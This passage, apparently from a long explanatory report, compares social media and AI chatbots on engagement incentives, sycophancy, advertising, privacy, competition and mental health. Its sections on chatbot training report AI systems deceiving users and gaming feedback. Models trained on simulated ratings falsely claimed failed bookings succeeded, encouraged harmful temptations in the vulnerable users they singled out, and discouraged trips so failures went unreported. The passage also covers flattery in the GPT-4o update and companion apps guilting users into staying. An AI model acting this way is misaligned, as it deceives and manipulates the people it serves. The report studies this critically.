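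Milli and colleagues also sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. So asking people what they want has its own bias, which matters for chatbots because developers train them by asking people. The audit covers only the top ten tweets at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

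### How a chatbot learns to please

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to give answers that people approve of. In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict the raters' choices:

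P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. The reward model can then replace the raters, who could never read enough answers themselves. The chatbot answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

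In practice there are several such scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company considers: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for the model, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these scores shape how the model behaves, much as the weights in a feed determine which posts appear first.

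Sycophancy can start with the raters, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. The reward model is trained only on which answer the rater preferred, so it can learn to reward agreement, and the chatbot then learns to agree. The risk is greater when users give the ratings, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because a user asking about their own essay or quarrel has more reason than a paid rater to enjoy a flattering answer.

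Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is quality plus 0.2 times approval, the honest answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.78. If approval counts as much as quality, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. The ranking changes when the weight on approval passes 0.5.

Tuning is also harder to reverse in a chatbot than in a feed. A feed applies its weights each time someone opens the app, so engineers can reorder posts by changing a number. A chatbot's developer applies the weights during training, and their effect becomes part of the model. Instructions can partly suppress an unwanted behavior, but removing it generally requires retraining the model or going back to an older version.

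### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

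OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

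OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behavior with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

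User approval therefore favored the update twice, once during training and again when OpenAI decided whether to release it. Facebook's comment weight worked similarly, since the company used interactions both to rank posts and to judge proposed fixes. OpenAI corrected the problem four days after the release began, while Facebook took years to correct its handling of the angry emoji. One likely reason is that the flattery was so crude that people noticed it at once. A milder version could have passed the same tests and attracted fewer complaints.

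### Training on simulated users

OpenAI's update mixed user ratings with other signals, so it does not show what those ratings would do alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the part of users.

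In one set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another set, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded answers that supported giving in, so the chatbot learned to encourage them to do so.

The researchers then changed the simulated users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from clues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. An engagement-ranked feed can also serve harmful material to the few people who respond to it, but here the software also wrote the material.

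Remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to change the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another AI model often worked better. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot started talking users out of their trips instead, which also let it avoid reporting a failure. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests.

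These results show what a training method can produce under conditions the researchers chose. No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment does not estimate how often commercial chatbots behave this way, but it shows why a good average score is weak reassurance: a test of typical users can miss behavior aimed at a small number of others.

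### Do people return for flattery?

If users prefer a sycophantic chatbot, a company has a commercial reason to leave it that way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the results describe models that developers have since replaced.

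The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

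The 13% figure is the closest thing here to a measure of engagement, but participants only reported an intention to return, and nobody checked whether they did. The comparison chatbot's answers were also disapproving, so part of the gap may come from a dislike of being criticized. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. In their trials, people often took neutral answers as agreement.

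*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found the opposite: people considered a more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference is statistically weak. The study's 1,500 participants worked through decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After stating which way they were leaning, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. For the flattering version, the gap was 59 points.

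On average, even the ordinary chatbot's one-sided advice moved people 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favored. It probably had the opposite effect because it also supplied facts and counterarguments that people had not considered.

The two studies are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and people chose endorsement. Conlon and Schwardmann started from the level of agreement in a typical chatbot and found that people did not want more. They suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. So competition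 may not make chatbots ever more flattering, but it gives companies little reason to go below the level users like, even where good advice would require it. The topic may also matter, because people probably have a stronger wish to hear that they were right about a fight with their sister than about an investment.

### Companion apps and the long goodbye

The clearest evidence of chatbots discouraging users from leaving comes from companion apps. Users often say goodbye before they stop, which gives the chatbot a chance to reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers checked each reply to the goodbye for emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"),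 a teasing hint of something still to come, or a refusal to let the user go.

| App | Goodbyes that got a manipulative reply | Showed ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let people leave. The audit does not establish why the other apps don't. Their developers may have written such replies into the instructions, or training on user reactions may have favored them. A model playing a clingy character may also be imitating fiction.

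De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the polite farewell, but by smaller amounts.

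Replies that hinted at something more kept participants talking by making them curious, while several of the other replies provoked annoyed answers. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Software that counts messages would record all of this as higher engagement.

In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it. A company would therefore keep the replies if it judged them by session length, but might drop them if it judged them by how many customers remained a year later.

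### What tests of current models find

How sycophantic the models in use in 2026 appear depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophancy with simple tests, such as stating something false and seeing whether the model agrees. The rate was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and test type. The models included GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used longer conversations. A simulated user sends five messages, responding to the chatbot's replies and pressing for the answer they want, for example by mentioning their anxiety about a performance review. Another AI model then judges whether the chatbot gave in without good reason. The eight widely used models in the study tended to give in under this sustained pressure.

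The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, and when they had two versions of one, they preferred a version that another model had already failed. The result does not show how often these chatbots give in during ordinary use. When the researchers told models to put accuracy first, some overcorrected and became cold and dismissive towards people who had described something painful.

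Anthropic publishes its own measure of sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5, over roughly 4,000 automated investigations of each model. Measuring sycophancy before release at least closes the gap in testing that allowed the GPT-4o update to be released. But Anthropic's scores cannot be compared with those of other companies, which use different tests.

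### Is there money in keeping people talking?

Chatbot companies have a serious reply to the comparison with feeds. Altman's point about scarce chips was an early version of it, and in August 2025 OpenAI said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about how long they stayed. The economics of a subscription support this:

monthly profit from a subscriber = fee − (number of answers × cost per answer)

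If a subscription costs $20 and each answer costs the company one cent, a subscriber who asks for 300 answers leaves the company $17, and one who asks for 1,500 leaves it $5. Extra use therefore reduces the company's profit, whereas an extra hour on Facebook brings in more advertising revenue. Business customers also push companies to make chatbots useful, because they want work finished sooner. Some of them pay by the amount of text, so longer answers bring in more money, but those customers can see the bill and have a reason to object.

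The argument is convincing for long sessions with general-purpose chatbots on a flat fee, but much weaker for return visits, which are also a form of engagement. A subscription makes money only if the customer renews it, and someone who feels that a chatbot understands them is likely to renew. OpenAI said in the same 2025 statement that it looks at whether users return. Some companion apps that charged users directly also pressured them to stay. Replika and Character.ai had no ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet more than a quarter of their replies to goodbyes were manipulative, about twice the rate of Chai, which did have ads. Six apps are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that an app can be manipulative without ads. Where a chatbot does carry ads, longer conversations can bring in enough revenue to cover their cost.

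Facebook's experience also shows the limits of a promise about time spent. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site after the 2018 change, and they did, but the weight given to comments caused trouble. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the weight given to user approval, both in training and in the decision to release a new version. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions that its A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but it gives no weights. Facebook's weights became public because a former employee leaked the documents.

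## What changes when advertising and personal data pay for the service?

A company funded by ads can earn more from its users by showing each person more ads or by charging advertisers more for each ad.

ad revenue = users × ads seen per user × average price per ad

Free access brings in more users, because a fee would turn people away. Ranking posts for engagement keeps users on the platform longer, so they see more ads. Personal data makes each ad more valuable. Suppose a shop will pay up to $20 for a new customer. If a platform shows the shop's ad to random people and one in 10,000 buys something, a thousand showings are worth $2. If personal data lets the platform pick people who are likelier to buy, and one in 1,000 does, the same thousand showings are worth $20.

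In 2024, ads brought in about $160 billion of Meta's $164 billion revenue. The company also gathers data from well beyond its own apps. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* cites a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies per user sending Facebook information about people's web activity. The same essay questions whether this targeting works, noting that Uber and Procter & Gamble cut their online ad spending by hundreds of millions of dollars and reported no drop in sales. But a platform has a reason to collect data as long as advertisers believe it helps.

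### How data left Facebook for Cambridge Analytica

The best-known misuse of that data began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 270,000 people installed it, many of them for a small payment. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on the installer's friends too, such as the pages they had liked, unless those friends had changed their settings. Against Facebook's rules, Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy.

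Facebook later estimated that the app had accessed the data of up to 87 million people, or roughly 320 for each person who installed it. Cambridge Analytica said it had received data on no more than 30 million. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the people affected until April 2018. By then Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy, had taken the story to *The Observer* and *The New York Times*. Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018.

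| Who took action | Year | Amount | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner | 2018 | £500,000 | Failing to protect users' data. This was the maximum under the law at the time |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 2019 | $5 billion | Breaking a 2012 privacy order, through this and other conduct |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | 2019 | $100 million | Misleading investors about the risk of misuse |
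| Facebook users, in a class action | 2022 | $725 million | Sharing data without consent. Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing |

The FTC's fine was a record for a privacy case and came to about 9% of Facebook's revenue for 2018.

It is doubtful that the data changed any votes. Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's presidential campaign, boasted that it could tailor messages to a voter's personality. After reviewing the company's files, the UK Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that some of its own staff thought it exaggerated them. Research on personality targeting gives the company's claims a little support. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that ads matched to personality brought up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But those ads sold products such as cosmetics, and critics objected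 that Facebook's software, rather than chance, had influenced who saw which ad. Political persuasion seems to be harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Nobody ran such an experiment on Cambridge Analytica's own work, so a small effect remains possible.

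Advertising also explains less of the case than many retellings suggest. Facebook did not sell Kogan the data. It gave app developers access because their quizzes and games made Facebook more attractive, and the friends feature worked as Facebook had built it. Facebook could have kept a promise never to sell data to advertisers, and Kogan would still have obtained the data. Chatbots now connect to outside apps too, so data could leak in a similar way, though a chatbot has no list of friends through which one careless user exposes hundreds of others.

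### How AI companies earn money

OpenAI has four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, fees from developers who build on its models, and ads. Ad revenue reached an annualized rate of $1 billion (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users, so ads brought in about a dollar a year for each of them. Meta earned nearly $50 in 2024 for each person who used its apps daily. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest subscription, costs $96 a year in the United States.

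Ads are therefore still a small business for OpenAI, with much room to grow. The dollar average understates what a user who sees ads is worth, because many of the billion users had ad-free paid subscriptions or lived in countries where ads had barely started.

Anthropic says in *Claude is a space to think* that it makes its money from business contracts and subscriptions. Google and Meta can pay for their chatbots with revenue from their existing advertising businesses.

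### Ads in ChatGPT

Altman once described ads as a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It then expanded the program to 31 European countries, the largest expansion so far according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* (2026). By October the program covered 89 countries.

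Adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, see the ads. Subscribers to more expensive plans do not, nor do users OpenAI believes are under 18. The ads are labeled and appear below answers, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to make an image. Ads are not allowed near conversations about health, mental health or politics.

In January, before the launch, OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). One was that ads would serve the company's mission by making AI more accessible. OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users would always have some way to avoid ads. On the remaining principle, it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

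EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that separate software writes the answers and finds the ads. The ad software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for ads close in meaning to the conversation. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company then ranks the candidates by several factors, including relevance and advertisers' bids. In February, OpenAI had mentioned only relevance.

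OpenAI doesn't share conversations with advertisers, but its own software uses them to sell advertising. With personalization on, the software can also use past chats, stored memories and earlier reactions to ads. A user who turns personalization off still sees ads based on the current conversation. Free users can remove ads if they accept fewer messages and give up tools such as image generation. In August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before it personalized their ads. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI gives no reason, but the most likely one is that privacy law is stricter there.

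Two gaps remain in the privacy promise. First, OpenAI says on its help page that it won't show ads *near* a conversation about depression, but not whether that conversation can affect which ads the same person sees next to a recipe a week later. Second, clicking an ad can reveal what a person was discussing. If a debt adviser pays to appear in chats about unpaid bills, OpenAI sends the adviser no names, but the adviser can infer that anyone who arrives through the ad was discussing unpaid bills. OpenAI plans limits on narrow targeting, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

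The promise about answers is harder to judge from outside. Separate software stops advertisers from buying mentions in answers, but it would not stop ads from influencing answers more slowly through the choice of model. If OpenAI tested two new versions of ChatGPT and users of one talked more about shopping, that version would earn more from ads even if no advertiser had influenced it. A company short of money might come to prefer that version. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Its promise about time spent does not cover return visits or ad clicks, which could also lead it to choose models this way.

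MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads did not perform, shortly before OpenAI announced that its ads had reached $1 billion. These complaints are anecdotal, but they put pressure on OpenAI to prove that its ads lead to sales, which is usually done by tracking what people do after seeing an ad. When the ads launched, advertisers received only totals, such as views and clicks. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced better measurement and partnerships for attribution, which means tracing a purchase back to an ad. Facebook's demand for data from thousands of other companies grew out of much the same need to prove that ads worked.

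### What the other companies chose

Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads and argues that even clearly separated ads do damage, because they give a company a reason to care how long people stay and how often they return. In its example, when a user mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads also has to consider whether there is something to sell. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once they are part of a company's revenue targets.

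ChatGPT's first year with ads partly supports this. The ads have spread to more countries and to a second part of the app, and OpenAI measures their effect more closely, but they are still labeled and separate from answers. Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, since it focuses on businesses and developers. It has also left open the option of revisiting the decision, provided it explains why.

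Google has moved towards putting ads in Gemini. In December 2025 its head of advertising said it had no current plans to do so, but by April 2026 another executive was open to the idea. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism then found a Google job listing for an engineering director to build the ads. According to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026), the listing describes software that combines clues from several messages to detect when someone might want to buy something. The listing also requires paid material to be clearly distinguishable. Google has not announced a launch date.

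A chatbot can supply data for advertising without showing any ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Google does not use the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos for targeted ads by default, but it may once a user connects them to certain AI services, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026). One of those services is AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search (Osmundson, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, 2026).

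### Would users notice a paid answer?

Most of these promises depend on keeping ads visibly separate from answers, and a 2024 experiment suggests why that matters. For *GenAI Advertising*, Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned that the chatbot had been inserting ads, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

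The experiment does not apply directly to ChatGPT, where ads sit outside the answer, and high ratings don't show that users would buy anything. But it suggests that users would be unlikely to notice if a company broke its promise. User ratings would not help either, because a developer that trained a chatbot on them could reward the hidden ads.

### Inferred secrets and told ones

Belli argues that chatbots threaten privacy more than social media did, because people tell chatbots about themselves directly, including things they have told nobody else. A social media platform has to infer what someone is like from their behavior, for example by guessing that a person who looks at many pictures of dogs owns a dog.

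Even before generative AI, people's activity on social media could be used to infer private traits and moods. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied 58,000 Facebook users and found that a statistical model could tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, using only the pages they had liked. In 2017 *The Australian* published a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser that the company could detect when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state.

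Even so, a company can only estimate from a like how probable it is that someone has a trait, while a sentence typed to a chatbot can state a diagnosis, its date and the name of the husband who hasn't been told. Belli is right that this is a more direct source of personal information than a feed was, with two qualifications. First, people also confided in each other through Facebook's private messages, so platforms received secrets too. Second, the company cannot always tell whom a chatbot conversation is about. Someone who asks about the symptoms of addiction may be worried about a brother or writing a novel, so the company still has to make inferences, though from much better evidence.

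Those secrets can also be exposed in ways that have nothing to do with ads. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, and the order stood for about four months. That summer, chats that people had chosen to share by link appeared in Google's search results, and OpenAI removed the option that had let this happen. Unlike doctors and lawyers, chatbot companies generally have no legal duty to keep what people tell them confidential. The United States also has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Belli points out that Europe's law arrived long after the social media companies had built their businesses. It was, however, in force before ChatGPT existed.

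### What holds users in place

People who dislike how a social network treats their data find it hard to leave mainly because their friends are there, and data portability has done little to change that. European law has given people the right to take their data to another service since 2018, and Facebook offers tools to download posts and transfer photographs. But someone who moves their photographs to a new network may find that nobody they know is there to see them. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Meta to let rival services exchange messages with WhatsApp, but it has no such rule for social networks.

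The information a chatbot has stored about a user is easier to move. With import tools from Anthropic and Google, a user asks the old chatbot to list what it remembers and pastes the list into the new one. Neither company needed a law to make it offer these tools, because a company with fewer users gains when switching is easy. The case for the portability rule that Sanders and Schneier propose would be stronger if a leading company began to block exports. An imported list of facts still leaves out much of what builds up over long use.

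### Is competition stronger among chatbots?

*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* calls antitrust law the biggest lever governments have over technology companies, but it has moved slowly against Meta. The FTC sued in December 2020, arguing that the company had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge Boasberg ruled against the agency five years later, because by then people spent most of their time on Meta's apps watching videos from strangers, and Meta had to compete with TikTok and YouTube for that time. Whatever harm the purchases had done in the meantime, the court was judging a different market from the one in which Meta made them.

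One antitrust remedy reached the AI market at an earlier stage. In 2024, a US court found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. In September 2025, the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals of that kind, including for Gemini, so that it could not repeat the tactic with chatbots.

Competition among chatbots looks stronger than it was among social networks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI belong to three companies, while Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all belong to Meta. The Gemini app's monthly users grew by 350 million, or about 54%, in a year to pass a billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 50% over roughly the same year. The similar growth rates suggest that the largest chatbot is not pulling away from its rivals, as it probably would if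 network effects were strong.

But Google and Meta still have an advantage in the phones and apps they already control. People joined WhatsApp because their friends used it, and Meta can use that position to favor its own chatbot. In late 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend the ban there, and the European Commission opened an investigation.

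Having several competing services doesn't guarantee users a choice about ads either. For now, a ChatGPT user who objects to ads can switch to Gemini or Claude without paying. If Google goes ahead with ads in Gemini, that user will have one fewer alternative, and the remaining free services without ads will need another way to pay for every answer.

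## What have social media and chatbots done to users' mental health?

Many people blame social media for a decline in young people's mental health. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) notes that the number of people aged 18 to 23 in the United States who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Social media spread over the same years, but many other things changed too, so the timing alone can't show what caused the rise.

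### Why it is hard to measure

In surveys, heavy users of social media often report feeling worse than light users, but this could happen even if social media did no harm. Depressed people may spend more time online, or a third factor may cause both. Braghieri and colleagues give the example of a breakup, which makes people unhappy and also leaves them with more free time. Separating cause from effect is probably even harder for companion chatbots, because loneliness is a reason to use them.

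People are also poor judges of how much they use their phones. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared self-reports with device logs, and found a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean that self-reports predict logged use perfectly.

Then there is the trouble with averages. Suppose that quitting a platform improves mood by 0.06 standard deviations on average. Every user might have improved by that barely noticeable amount. Or 6% of users might have improved by a full standard deviation, a large change in anyone's life, while the other 94% stayed the same:

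0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0 = 0.06

The average is the same in both cases. Comparing subgroups can help if researchers know which ones to look at and have enough people in each.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to one group of US colleges after another. A student's access therefore depended on when her college's turn came, and not on how she was feeling. Braghieri and colleagues combined the opening dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health, and made comparisons of this form:

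effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at colleges whose access stayed the same

In an invented example, if depression rose from 25% to 28% of students at colleges that had just got Facebook, and from 25% to 26% elsewhere, the method would attribute two percentage points of the rise to Facebook. The subtraction removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of national trends. The method assumes that the two groups of colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel, so the researchers checked whether they were already diverging before Facebook arrived.

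Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to an estimated two more students in every hundred with depression, on top of a base of 25. The effect was stronger for students who had more reason to compare themselves unfavorably with others, such as those who lived off campus or had less money. Facebook also changed what students believed about their classmates' drinking, but not about their use of other drugs, which matches what people posted at the time.

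Facebook was then a much simpler product, with profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. That makes the 0.085 figure a doubtful guide to Instagram or TikTok. It is still informative about causes, because a site without a feed can't have done harm by ranking posts for engagement. Seeing classmates' social lives was apparently enough to cause harm, and ranking posts better would not remove that exposure.

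### Paying people to stay away

Experiments avoid self-selection by randomly choosing who quits. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 1,700 Facebook users to take part in one before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated their accounts for four weeks freed up roughly an hour a day and reported wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who didn't.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They offered some participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about quitting, so the treatment group was less likely to report feeling better just because the researchers seemed to expect it. Participants reported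 how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Among 19,857 Facebook users, deactivating their accounts improved mood by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. The average psychological intervention, such as a mindfulness course, has an effect of 0.27. Among 15,585 Instagram users, the improvement was 0.041. Reason (2025) objected to presenting the Instagram result as a finding, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. That objection is fair for the average, but among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as for any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

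These numbers may not capture the full effect of social media, for several reasons. People who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with those apps rather than with time offline. Participants also left while their friends stayed, which can be unpleasant in itself, as the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' TikTok experiment seem to have expected. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. All participants were at least 18, although the public debate is mostly about younger teenagers.

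### Haidt and his critics

The best-known case against social media is *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Haidt argues that between about 2010 and 2015 smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play and face-to-face friendship, and that this caused the rise in teenage anxiety and depression, especially among girls. He recommends no social media before 16.

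Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed it in *Nature* and rejected the central claim. Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Any link may arise because young people who are already struggling use the platforms more or differently. The review also named other possible causes of distress among American teenagers, including economic hardship, gun violence and the opioid epidemic. The 72-country study of Facebook's spread supports Odgers's view, as it found no sign of widespread psychological harm.

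In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies had already reached a similar position, concluding that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. But the committee did not declare the platforms safe. It described ways they can hurt some young people and ways they help, and it asked for better research and industry standards.

Haidt makes a good argument that the small correlations could miss harm to whole groups because they compare individuals. Once most of a class socializes through phones, a girl without a social media account is left out and may be as unhappy as the girls who scroll all evening. A comparison of users with non-users would then find little difference, even if social media had made all of them worse off.

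The college study partly tests whether group effects are much larger than individual ones, because Facebook reached entire campuses at once. If they were, the study should have found much more harm than the experiments in which people quit alone, but its figure of 0.085 is close to their 0.09 and 0.060. The comparison is rough, since the product, the years and the people all differ, and a few semesters may be too short for a childhood to change. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the group effect is many times larger. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That would be a serious harm, though most of the rise would have other causes.

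Newer studies follow the same children over time to see whether heavy use comes before low mood or after it, and their results conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This counts against Odgers' explanation. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that time on social media led to later emotional problems. Both studies relied on children's self-reports. On balance, the evidence favors a small average harm, probably larger for some girls and young women. Haidt's claim that social media is the main cause of the teenage decline remains unproven.

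Haidt has since told Huamani and Ortutay that AI is "a much bigger threat to children even than social media", mainly because children form attachments to chatbots and hand thinking over to them. Research on social media feeds cannot test this claim.

### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

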